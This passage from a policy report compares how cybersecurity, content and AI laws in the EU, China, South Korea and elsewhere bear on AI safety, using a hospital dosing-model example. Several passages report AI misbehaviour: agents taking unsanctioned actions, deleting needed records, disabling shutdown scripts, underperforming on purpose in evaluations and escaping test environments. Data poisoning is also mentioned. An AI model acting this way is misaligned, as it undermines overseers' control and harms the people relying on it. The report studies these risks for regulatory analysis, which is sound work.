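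Roughly speaking, the February 2025 index and Digital Policy Alert's comparison differ in which laws they count. The index included general computer laws, so laws written for AI safety looked rare. Digital Policy Alert starts from AI laws, which excludes most other laws, so safety makes up a larger share even though no country has changed its law.

The project's earlier study, *The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024), compared how national AI rules put into practice the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. It broke eleven AI rulebooks into individual requirements and sorted these by policy area. According to Digital Policy Alert, more than half of the requirements concerned either compliance and transparency or standards for design and testing. Content moderation, consumer protection and data governance were less common. Counting requirements in this way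 can show that lawmakers ask for testing more often than for the removal of content, which readers could not learn from a list of the rules' titles.

A comparison of AI rulebooks cannot show how common AI laws are, because it leaves out places that have none. In the survey by Adams and colleagues, 31 of the 135 countries have no AI framework of any kind on any of the 17 topics. Safety could be the leading subject of every AI law and still be missing from the law of most countries.

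### Which survey to use

The best survey depends on what a reader wants to know.

| Question | Survey | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Does a country have any official text on AI safety or security? | Adams and colleagues | Whether the text is binding, and whether it deals with safety or only with security |
| Has a government set up institutions, testing and incident reporting for advanced AI? | World Internet Conference | The individual indicator, since the averages hide large gaps |
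| Which risks does a provision name, and whom does it bind? | Schwab and colleagues | Whether national security law, which they exclude, adds anything |
| What do AI laws require most often? | Digital Policy Alert | How many countries have such a law in the first place |

Among the four surveys, only the one by Adams and colleagues has evidence on most countries in Africa and the Caribbean, while the one by Schwab and colleagues has none on the United States or China. A reader interested in a particular country may therefore have to use a survey on a slightly different question and then look up the law itself.

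None of the four surveys tests the claim that most national AI safety laws are really about cybersecurity. That would require collecting general computer security laws and AI laws under the same selection rule and comparing them. Adams and colleagues include cybersecurity in a country's score, but they take that measure from an outside dataset and keep it separate from their search for AI frameworks. The World Internet Conference excludes general cybersecurity rules, and the other two surveys select texts for their AI content. These choices make sense for studying AI rules, but they leave open how much a general cybersecurity law requires of someone who builds or uses an AI system.

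## What cybersecurity and online content laws require of AI

A general cybersecurity law can require a lot of a company that builds or uses AI, if it covers that company. Most such laws identify the organisations or computer systems that a country most depends on, require the people in charge of them to manage security risks, let officials order audits, and set penalties. Some governments also regulate the security of products before they go on sale. Online content laws instead impose duties that depend on what a service shows people.

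The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (NIS2, 2022) sets security rules for organisations, and its *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets them for products.

### Which organisations NIS2 covers

NIS2 covers medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, from energy to postal services, and some smaller ones whose failure would do serious damage. Health care is one of the sectors, so the law almost certainly applies to the hospital with the dosing model. A large hospital is an "essential entity" and faces stricter supervision than an "important entity", the law's other class.

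Many AI developers could come under NIS2, even though its list has no entry for them. The list includes cloud computing providers, and a recital (an explanatory paragraph) in the Cyber Resilience Act confirms that this covers software that customers use over the internet. If the software company runs the model on its own servers and the hospital connects to it, the company is therefore probably a cloud provider. The list also includes research organisations, which NIS2 defines as bodies that do applied research for commercial purposes, and this might fit some AI laboratories. A company that only publishes a model for others to download may have no duties under NIS2, even if many hospitals use the model.

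A cloud provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in a member state where it offers services. If it does not, any such state can take legal action against it. European regulators therefore have some power over foreign developers, but only over how well they protect their systems.

NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 17 October 2024. These laws can be stricter than the directive, so the hospital's exact duties depend on the national statute.

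### Risk management, audits and penalties

NIS2 requires organisations to take security measures in proportion to the risks they face. At a minimum, these include backups, access controls, encryption policies, staff training, secure software development and checks on suppliers. Directors must approve the measures and take training, and national law must make it possible to hold them liable if their organisation breaks these rules.

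The hospital therefore has to control which people and programs, including the AI model, can reach its patient records. It also needs a way to keep treating patients if the model goes offline. When it chooses suppliers, it must consider how securely they develop their products. This last duty could be the most useful for AI, since the hospital can demand better security from a developer that NIS2 does not cover.

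If the software company is a cloud provider, NIS2 requires it to protect the systems behind its service, which hold the model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training). The directive does not mention weights, but the level of protection it requires depends on how likely and how severe an incident would be, including its effects on society. A company with an especially dangerous model should therefore have to guard it more closely.

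Officials can inspect an important entity or order a security audit once they have some evidence of a breach. For essential entities, they can also carry out regular audits and random checks without such evidence. An auditor would want to know who can log in to the dosing system and whether the backups work, but the listed measures don't require the auditor to check whether the doses are right.

Member states must set the maximum fine for essential entities at no less than €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For important entities, the figures are €7 million and 1.4 per cent. If an essential entity keeps ignoring orders, the authorities can seek to have its chief executive temporarily banned from management. Each country decides whether to fine public administration bodies, so a state-owned hospital might not face a fine.

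Duties on general-purpose AI mostly fall on organisations that governments already regulated for other reasons, as Schwab and colleagues found more widely. The hospital was already under security supervision when it bought an AI model, which became another system on its network.

### Product security under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act came into force in December 2024. Manufacturers already have to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents, but the Act's main requirements apply only from 11 December 2027. From then on, a manufacturer must assess a product's cybersecurity risks and sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The product must resist unauthorised access and tampering, and the manufacturer must keep testing its security and fixing vulnerabilities, usually for at least five years. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent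 of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Whether the EU Cyber Resilience Act covers an AI product depends largely on where the software runs. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission adopted in July 2026, the Act covers software that users download, install or otherwise run on their own systems, but normally excludes software that runs remotely. A chatbot on a website is therefore usually outside the Act.

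The Act probably covers a phone app for the same chatbot, along with the model on the company's servers, because it counts remote processing as part of a product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer is responsible for its design. If a start-up's app relies on another company's model, the recitals suggest that the Act does not cover the model, since the start-up did not design it or have it designed.

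A file of model weights is harder to classify. The Act defines software as computer code, and the March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) described code as either machine code or source code. Weights are neither, although developers usually supply weights together with the software that runs them.

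Orrick explains that open-source software is generally not on the market, in the Act's sense, if people can get it for free, but it can be if the publisher uses it to make money from other products. Software counts as open source only if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and some "open" AI models have more restrictive licences. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer, which could include a firm that retrains a downloaded model and sells the result.

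The Act excludes medical devices. If the software company markets its dosing tool as a medical device, the EU's medical devices regulation applies instead, which requires evidence of safety and performance as well as security. A general-purpose model that the company sells without a medical purpose probably would not count as a device, even if doctors ask it about doses.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act addresses some AI products directly. It lists general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes as important products, which face stricter checks before sale. Under a recital, manufacturers of products that are also high-risk systems under the EU AI Act should consider attempts by unauthorised third parties to change how the system behaves. One example is data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in a model's training data. A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements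 can also satisfy the AI Act's article on cybersecurity, but the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness apply separately.

### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore's Cybersecurity Act and Malaysia's Cyber Security Act 2024 rely more on officials to decide whom they cover. Singapore's government has been bringing the 2024 amendments to its 2018 act into force in stages. Malaysia's act took effect in August 2024.

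| | NIS2 | Singapore | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the law comes to apply | Mainly by sector and size | A commissioner designates critical systems and certain organisations | Bodies that lead each sector designate critical organisations |
| Risk assessment | Continuing duty | At least once a year | At least once a year |
| Audit | Regular for essential entities, after evidence of a breach for others | At least every two years | At least every two years |
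| Does an incident require an act without lawful authority? | No | Yes | Yes |

The intervals in the table apply to critical systems in Singapore and designated organisations in Malaysia. Neither country's act has an equivalent to the Cyber Resilience Act's rules for products.

Singapore's original act mainly bound the owners of critical systems. The amendment requires providers of essential services that depend on someone else's computers to obtain binding security commitments from the owner. If a designated hospital service relied on an AI model on a vendor's servers, the hospital would have to put security terms in its contract with the vendor. The amendment also creates two categories, one for major cloud and data centre providers and one for organisations that hold sensitive information or perform functions of national importance. An AI developer could fit either category, but it would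 have duties only after the commissioner designated it.

Malaysia's 11 critical sectors include health care and "science, technology and innovation", so the act could cover both the hospital and an AI laboratory. An organisation that skips a risk assessment or audit can be fined RM200,000, and the person responsible could go to prison for up to three years. The act also requires licences for firms that sell penetration testing, which means trying to break into a client's systems to find weaknesses. A firm that tested the dosing model for wrong answers would not need a licence, because that isn't penetration testing.

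### Online content laws in the UK and Australia

Content laws do not depend on an attack, but they cover only certain services and certain kinds of material.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 regulates services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Providers of the first two must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and take down illegal posts they learn about. They have further duties if children are likely to use the service. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

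In an open letter in November 2024, Ofcom explained how the UK's Online Safety Act applies to generative AI. On a service where users share content, the Act treats an AI-generated image the same as one made by a person. A chatbot that searches the web can be a search service, and a tool that generates pornography must keep children out. As passed, the Act does not cover a chatbot that has none of these features and only answers one user at a time. The government announced in February 2026 that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots, so this gap may have closed since.

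The hospital's false health advice would probably fall outside the Act too. The hospital published the page itself, so no user has shared it, and the Act contains no general duty to remove false advice to adults. The Act does make it a crime to send a message knowing it is false and intending to cause harm, but a hospital that believed its model was right has not committed that crime.

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 lets the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, set binding industry standards. One for a broad category of websites and apps took effect in December 2024 and covers the worst kinds of material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist propaganda. It explicitly includes generative AI services that could produce such material, unless their controls make the risk immaterial, and requires providers to test their models for this risk and reduce it. It also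 places duties on platforms that distribute models for download. Breaches can bring penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

This is the closest any law in this group comes to a duty of AI safety. A provider has to consider what its model could generate, even if no one has yet used it for that purpose or broken into its systems. Schwab and colleagues explain that this matters particularly for sexual images of children, because a model's ability to generate them depends on its training data and safety tuning. A regulator who only orders the removal of images is acting after the important decisions about both have been made.

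The standard has already had some effect. The eSafety Commissioner reported in November 2025 that a company behind three popular "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, had withdrawn the services from Australia after a formal warning. The case shows that a national regulator can influence a foreign AI provider, though users may well have found other services.

### Russia's information law

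Two Russian laws of March 2019 amended the country's main statute on information. One lets the prosecutor general's office have websites blocked, without a court order, for spreading false information of public importance that threatens life, health or public order. The other covers online material that shows, in indecent form, "clear disrespect" for society, the state or its official bodies. Website owners have about a day to remove such material before the authorities can block it.

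The first of these amendments could apply to the hospital's health advice, which is false and threatens health. But officials decide what is false, and they can use the same power against an accurate report that embarrasses them. Neither amendment requires anyone to test an AI model. A developer could comply by making a chatbot refuse to discuss the government, without improving its advice on medicines.

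The Global Network Initiative is an alliance of companies and civil society groups that works on free expression. Its *"Hard" Governance in AI Development* notes that Russia and China take the same approach to AI models, restricting what they may produce using each country's own definition of illegal content, which includes political and ideological requirements. Counting the Russian amendments as AI safety law alongside the Australian standard is therefore misleading, although both regulate content.

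### What these laws contribute to AI safety

Security law probably contributes most to AI safety by protecting model weights. Someone who steals a model can run it without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse. A duty to control access makes that theft harder. The protection is incomplete because the duty covers only developers that fall into a listed category or that an official has designated, and neither condition depends directly on how dangerous the model is.

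Security law also helps against data poisoning, at least when an intruder alters training data that a company stores. The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to protect data and programs from unauthorised changes. General security duties apply less clearly when an attacker posts misleading text on a public website and the developer collects it, because nobody has broken into the developer's systems. The Act's recital on high-risk AI systems does mention poisoning, so manufacturers of those products can't easily ignore it.

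Security law also deals with a model's unreliability when the model's mistakes create vulnerabilities in software. Ludvigsen (2025) argues in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* that companies that use language models to build security systems risk breaching their duties under EU law, because the models make mistakes and their output is hard to trace. Some of the evidence on mistakes comes from studies of coding assistants in 2022 and 2023, and models have become far better at programming since then, but the legal point still holds. If a model writes a faulty login page for the hospital, security law requires someone to fix it because the fault is a vulnerability, whereas a fatal dose recommended by the same model may involve no vulnerability to fix.

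### Whether a duty of resilience covers the remaining failures

Cybersecurity law could also be read more broadly, as covering AI failures that involve no attacker. NIS2 defines an incident as any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, so a flood in the server room or a botched software update can qualify. It also requires organisations to take an "all-hazards approach". On this reading, an AI failure is another hazard, and organisations that must be resilient already have to prepare for it.

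The objection is right about some failures. Suppose the hospital asks an AI agent to remove duplicate patient records, and it deletes thousands of records that doctors still need. The agent has acted against its instructions. This is an incident under NIS2 even without an intruder, because the hospital has lost data. The duties to limit access and keep backups help here. Such behaviour is possible. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

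Singapore's and Malaysia's definitions fit the deleted records less well, because both require an act without lawful authority and the hospital had authorised the agent to change its records. A prosecutor could argue that this permission did not extend to records still in use. Lack of authority would be easier to show if the agent had broken into another organisation's computers, since nobody there had given it permission.

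The objection is much weaker for the fatal dose, which leaves the records and the model intact. The model may have given the same bad advice since the hospital installed it, in which case no event has compromised it. Even if a court accepted that a dosing service loses its integrity when it recommends fatal doses, the hospital could put every measure on NIS2's list in place without testing the doses the model recommends.

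The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to consider users' health and safety, but only as part of preventing cybersecurity incidents and limiting their effects. A recital explicitly acknowledges that products may pose other safety risks. The EU's legislators chose to leave these to other product laws, or to the general product safety regulation if no other law applies, rather than cover them in security law.

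Resilience is least relevant to dangerous capabilities. If a paying customer asks a model how to make a nerve agent and receives a workable answer, the service has worked as designed for an authorized user. There is nothing to restore from a backup, and a security audit of the developer could find no problems. Australia's content standard might apply, because it covers some instruction in crime.

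## China's AI rules and their basis in cybersecurity law

China regulates AI without a general AI statute. Government departments have issued rules on particular kinds of AI service, citing the 2016 Cybersecurity Law as part of their legal basis. Technical standards and a governance framework add detail. Together, these measures cover much more of what an AI system does than the cybersecurity laws of Singapore or Malaysia, although a good deal of the coverage is content control.

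China once planned a single AI law. According to Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025), the State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. It dropped the draft from its 2025 plan and promised only to advance legislative work on AI's healthy development.

### The Cybersecurity Law and Article 20

The Cybersecurity Law requires "network operators" to protect their systems and their users' data, and puts stricter duties on operators of critical infrastructure. It also requires network operators to stop prohibited information from spreading and to report it. A company that runs a chatbot online is a network operator, so all the general duties apply to it, whether or not they mention AI.

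The national legislature's Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) translates the new Article 20, whose two paragraphs both set out what "the state" shall do. Under the first, the state shall support AI research, promote training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. Under the second, it shall support new methods of cybersecurity management and the use of AI to improve protection.

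Article 20 places no duty on any company, and none of the penalties in the amendment refers to it. Its main value is as a foundation for later rules, according to a lawyer quoted by Caixin. The first draft of the amendment, in September 2025, did not mention AI. The clause was added after legislators, local authorities and members of the public asked for one.

The rest of the amendment has more immediate consequences. A new Article 3 places cybersecurity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The amendment also raises the maximum fine for critical infrastructure operators that neglect their security duties from 1 million yuan to 10 million (about US$1.4 million), according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Regulators can now also fine a company for a first offence instead of only warning it, according to Mondaq's *Revisions To Cybersecurity Law Completed, Maximum Penalty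 Cap Reaches RMB 10 Million* (2025).

The new fines are steeper for content than for security. An ordinary network operator that neglects its security duties faces an initial fine of up to 50,000 yuan, while one that fails to stop prohibited information faces up to 500,000 yuan. In the worst cases, the fine for a content failure can reach 10 million yuan, the same as for a security failure that disables critical infrastructure.

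### The rules on particular AI services

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads on most of the AI rules, often jointly with other departments. The table shows the five main sets of rules.

| Subject and start date | Legal basis | Who is bound | Main duties | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, March 2022 | Cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws | Services that recommend or rank content | Let users switch off personalisation; register algorithms that can shape public opinion | Up to 100,000 yuan in serious cases |
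| Deep synthesis, January 2023 | The same three laws | Services that generate or alter media | Label misleading material; check users' identities | Penalties in other laws |
| Generative AI, August 2023 | The same three, plus a law on scientific progress | Services offered to the public in China | Use lawful training data; block illegal content; handle complaints | Penalties in those laws, or suspension |
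| Content labelling, September 2025 | Cybersecurity Law and the three earlier sets of AI rules | Online services that generate or spread AI content | Add visible labels and labels in the file's metadata | Penalties in other laws |
| Human-like services, July 2026 | Civil Code, cybersecurity and data security laws (as cited in the draft) | Providers of AI companions; app stores | Assess safety; protect users from dependence and self-harm | Up to 200,000 yuan, unless another law sets a penalty |

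The rules overlap, so one chatbot can fall under several of them. The earliest set covers news feeds and product rankings, and the second, on "deep synthesis", covers synthetic media such as face swaps. The generative AI rules are broader, and they expressly apply to foreign providers. CADE's *Overview of AI policy in 15 jurisdictions* explains that they cover language models as well as image and audio generators.

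Limits on departmental fines help explain why these rules rely on the Cybersecurity Law. A 2021 State Council notice caps the fines a department can create on its own at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan where a breach harms life or health. Both sums are trivial for a large technology company. The 10-million-yuan fines come from a statute, so a department that wants a serious financial penalty has to tie its rule to a statute. Departments can also suspend services under their own rules, which may be a stronger threat than a fine.

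Among China's AI rules, those on human-like services most closely regulate how a system treats its users. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that simulate a personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to children, emotionally manipulate users into harmful decisions, or design a service to cause addiction. If a user seems suicidal, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The rules do not cover customer service bots or work assistants.

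Rules on AI agents are less developed. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a policy that the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued in May 2026. The policy lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the policy, developers should become better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over decisions. Such a policy normally carries no fine of its own. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which would be stronger.

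### How a public chatbot reaches the market

Suppose the software company from the hospital example wants to offer a health chatbot to the Chinese public. The generative AI rules require a security assessment and a filing with the regulator if a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the CAC applies this requirement to public chatbots generally.

A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets out how to do the assessment. It has been in force since 1 November 2025, and its list of 31 risks begins with violations of core socialist values. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei's cloud business and DeepSeek helped draft it.

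The company first samples each source of training data, both before and after collecting from it, and must reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then prepares a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It also prepares two banks of at least 500 questions each, one for questions the chatbot should refuse and one for questions it should answer. The company updates the question banks monthly.

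The standard sets these minimum samples and pass rates:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
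| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question. The questions the chatbot should answer cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health, so it has to discuss politics in an acceptable way.

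The company sends its assessment to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews the documents and can test the chatbot before passing the application to the national office. This process is called filing, and the company cannot launch until the regulator accepts the filing. The company also files details of its algorithm. A firm that builds a product on another firm's filed model can usually go through a shorter registration.

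After launch, the company has to label the chatbot's output, employ people to monitor the service, and reassess the service after important updates. If the company later adds an AI companion, the rules on human-like services require a separate safety assessment before launch, and another when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Before listing the app, app stores must check that the company has done the required safety assessment.

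### How a voluntary standard becomes a condition of approval

The standard is formally voluntary. The "GB/T" in its number marks it as a recommended national standard, and ignoring it does not by itself lead to a fine. But its introduction says it supports filing, testing and evaluation. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* similarly treats an earlier draft as a supporting document that adds practical detail to the generative AI rules. A company without the test results would struggle to show the CAC that it had met those rules, so passing the tests is in practice a condition of launching.

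It is less certain how strictly regulators apply the whole standard. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that its stricter measures can be enforced, because competition is fierce and companies release new models quickly. Regulators do enforce the filing requirement. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a Chinese-language review of developments in 2025, describes a national campaign against unfiled models and other misuse of AI, and finds that penalties around the country mostly concern content safety and filing. In Shanghai, platforms had taken down more than 2,700 rule-breaking AI agents by June 2025. According to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors led to another increase in enforcement in 2026.

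Passing the test is also weak evidence that a health chatbot is safe. An answer recommending a fatal dose would fall under two of the 31 risks, which are endangering someone's health and, for services such as medical information, content that grossly contradicts common scientific knowledge. The standard requires only 20 questions on each. If a bank of 2,000 questions has only that minimum, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 20 questions on these two risks. The chatbot could get all of them wrong and still score 98 per cent.

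The eight risks listed under core socialist values, which include terrorism, violence and pornography as well as subversion and separatism, need at least 50 questions each, so about 200 of these questions would appear in the same sample. A chatbot that failed all of them would score no more than about 80 per cent and would not pass. The company could add more medical questions, and the standard calls for extra protection when a service provides medical information. The standard also requires measures to improve accuracy, but an assessor only checks that such measures exist, because there is no separate pass rate for accuracy.

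### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The standards committee behind these tests, TC260, also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. It has released a new version every September since 2024. The third came out at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week in 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

Each version of the framework has given more attention to loss of control. According to The Standard, the 2024 version could not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Party's continuing focus on information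 content.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports that models have already disabled a shutdown script to keep working, performed worse on purpose during evaluations, or broken out of a test environment into real systems. It warns that an agent with a legitimate goal could launch a cyberattack on its own initiative, and sets the aim of keeping AI under human control at all times. Its list of model risks begins with "hallucination", or made-up output, such as a wrong dose of medicine.

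The framework also covers many risks that other countries would not class as AI safety, such as the loss of chips and software through foreign export controls. OhmyNews' Korean article *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* also lists threats to state ideology and cultural diversity. It describes the framework's advice on agents, which includes giving each one a unique identity and as few permissions as possible, and having a person approve its riskiest actions.

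The framework is not legally binding on developers. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) describes its measures as recommendations. But according to OhmyNews, the framework's ideas pass into national standards, then into rules for particular industries, and finally into company practice. Content rules have already gone through most of these stages. The framework had covered loss of control for two years by September 2026, but the mandatory standard on agents was still being drafted.

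### Sorting China's rules by risk

The six questions from the re-count of the 2025 survey help distinguish these instruments. The Cybersecurity Law and the departmental rules are in force and binding, while the framework is guidance and the generative AI standard gets its force from the filing process. All of them name AI, but the Cybersecurity Law does so only in an article that does not bind companies. The departmental rules apply before and after launch.

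The harms they address, and whether those harms need an attacker, vary within each instrument.

| Instrument | Content control | Security of systems | Safety of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | Stop prohibited information | Protect networks and data | No duty on companies |
| Generative AI rules and standard | Filter training data and answers | Look for hidden backdoors; monitor for injection attacks | Limited checks on health risks and accuracy |
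| Rules on human-like services | Block subversive or obscene content | Encrypt users' conversations | Prevent manipulation and dependence; respond to suicidal users |
| Framework 3.0 | Advice on illegal content | Advice on theft and data poisoning | Advice on hallucination and loss of control |

Duties that assume an attacker appear only in the security column, where they are the majority. The rules on human-like services come closest to binding AI safety law, because they cover harm that can occur without an attacker, such as an AI companion encouraging a lonely user to commit suicide. But these rules also control content, and the provider's duties begin with a long list of prohibited content.

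The generative AI rules apply to services offered to the public. They would probably cover false advice on a hospital's public health page, but probably not a fatal dose recommended by a model that only the hospital's own doctors use. That error would go unregulated unless the regulations on medical devices or hospitals dealt with it. A developer that publishes a model's weights without running a public service could also avoid the filing process.

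### Speed and political control

Supporters of this structure can point to how quickly it produces rules. AI Spectrum India's *China releases draft rules for AI-powered human-like interaction services* reports that public consultation on the draft rules for human-like services closed on 25 January 2026. The final rules were in force less than six months later, with no need for a vote in the legislature. China can also hold products back while it writes the rules. In 2023, companies delayed their chatbots for months until the generative AI rules were ready, according to The Standard. A general AI law might have given developers clearer duties, but it had created none after two years on the legislative plan.

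Critics can answer that the system moves fastest on the subjects that matter most to the Party. The fines, the number of test questions and the pattern of enforcement support this view, as does a September 2026 article by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* lists the article's six AI risks. Political security comes first, and the others include cyberattacks, leaks of secrets and military uses, but not loss of control.

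The critics have the stronger argument about binding rules. China has tested chatbots for political content before launch since 2023, but its standard still has no test for whether a model obeys a command to shut down. None of the 31 risks specifically covers help with making weapons, although the catch-all category of illegal content might. The critics' argument is weaker on what Chinese experts worry about. Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently.

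Regulators could use the existing system to improve AI safety without a new statute. The CAC's filing process can already keep a chatbot off the market, and the standard behind it sets out question banks, samples and pass rates. Regulators could require more medical questions for a health chatbot, with a separate pass rate so that good answers about history could not offset potentially fatal ones about doses. For agents, the mandatory standard could include tests of whether a system stays within its permissions and stops when told to.

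## EU and South Korean duties on AI developers

The EU and South Korea each have a general AI law, the kind of law that China removed from its legislative plan. Both laws impose duties on developers of powerful models, and most of these duties apply even if nobody attacks the model. The EU's AI Act is stricter on the models, but legislators have postponed its rules for AI in settings such as hospitals. South Korea's Basic Act on AI already covers those settings, but its largest fine is about US$20,000, and the government has suspended fines until January 2027.

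### High-risk systems and general-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. Beyond these bans, its most demanding duties depend on what a system is for or how powerful a model is.

A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if it serves a purpose listed in the Act, such as choosing between job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models have duties however customers use the models, and heavier duties if a model poses "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* describes this as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

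The software company in the hospital example could have both kinds of duties. It trains a general-purpose model, and if it also sells a dosing tool as a medical device that an outside body must check before sale, the tool is a high-risk system. The hospital is a deployer, so its main duties would be to follow the tool's instructions and have competent staff oversee it.

### Safety and security in Article 15

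Article 15 of the AI Act sets both safety and security duties. It requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life (European Commission, *Article 15*). Each property corresponds to a different failure at the hospital.

| Property | What Article 15 requires | Example of a failure | Does it need an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | An appropriate level, which the provider states in the instructions | The untouched model recommends a fatal dose | No |
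| Robustness | As much resilience as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings | Hospital software sends a child's weight in pounds instead of kilograms | No |
| Cybersecurity | Resilience to outsiders who try to change how the system behaves | An intruder alters the model or poisons its training data | Yes |

A pure security law such as NIS2 deals mainly with the last row. Article 15 also covers systems that keep learning after release. If the dosing tool retrains itself on doses that doctors approved, many of which it had suggested, its own mistakes could become training data. The provider has to reduce this risk as far as possible.

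Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't set a minimum. It also requires the European Commission to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods. If a provider stated that its tool gets 97 per cent of doses right, a regulator would still have to decide whether that was appropriate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in this article and in the corresponding rules for general-purpose models.

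### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Article 15 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties on high-risk systems just before many of them were due to start. It left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

| Rules | Start date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | In force |
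| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then | In force for newer models |
| The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| Transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI system | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | In force |
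| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Postponed from August 2027 |

The postponement will affect some products for much longer than a year. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start, the rules apply only if its design later changes significantly. The company could launch its dosing tool in July 2028 and keep selling the same design to private hospitals without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

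The Omnibus also tightened the Act in one respect, by adding the ban on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. A company may not market a system made to produce such material. It also may not market a system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it, unless the company has taken reasonable measures to prevent this. Like Australia's content standard, the ban makes providers consider what their systems could generate before anyone misuses them.

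### Which models pose systemic risk

The Act uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to identify the most powerful models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language. Above 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The Commission is reviewing this higher threshold.

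Compute is an imperfect measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The Council of the European Union's final text of the Act gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model passes the compute threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel.

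A developer of a general-purpose model must document it, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers of models with freely available weights are exempt from some of these duties, unless the models pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission's guidance, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only in exceptional cases.

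### The four duties in Article 55

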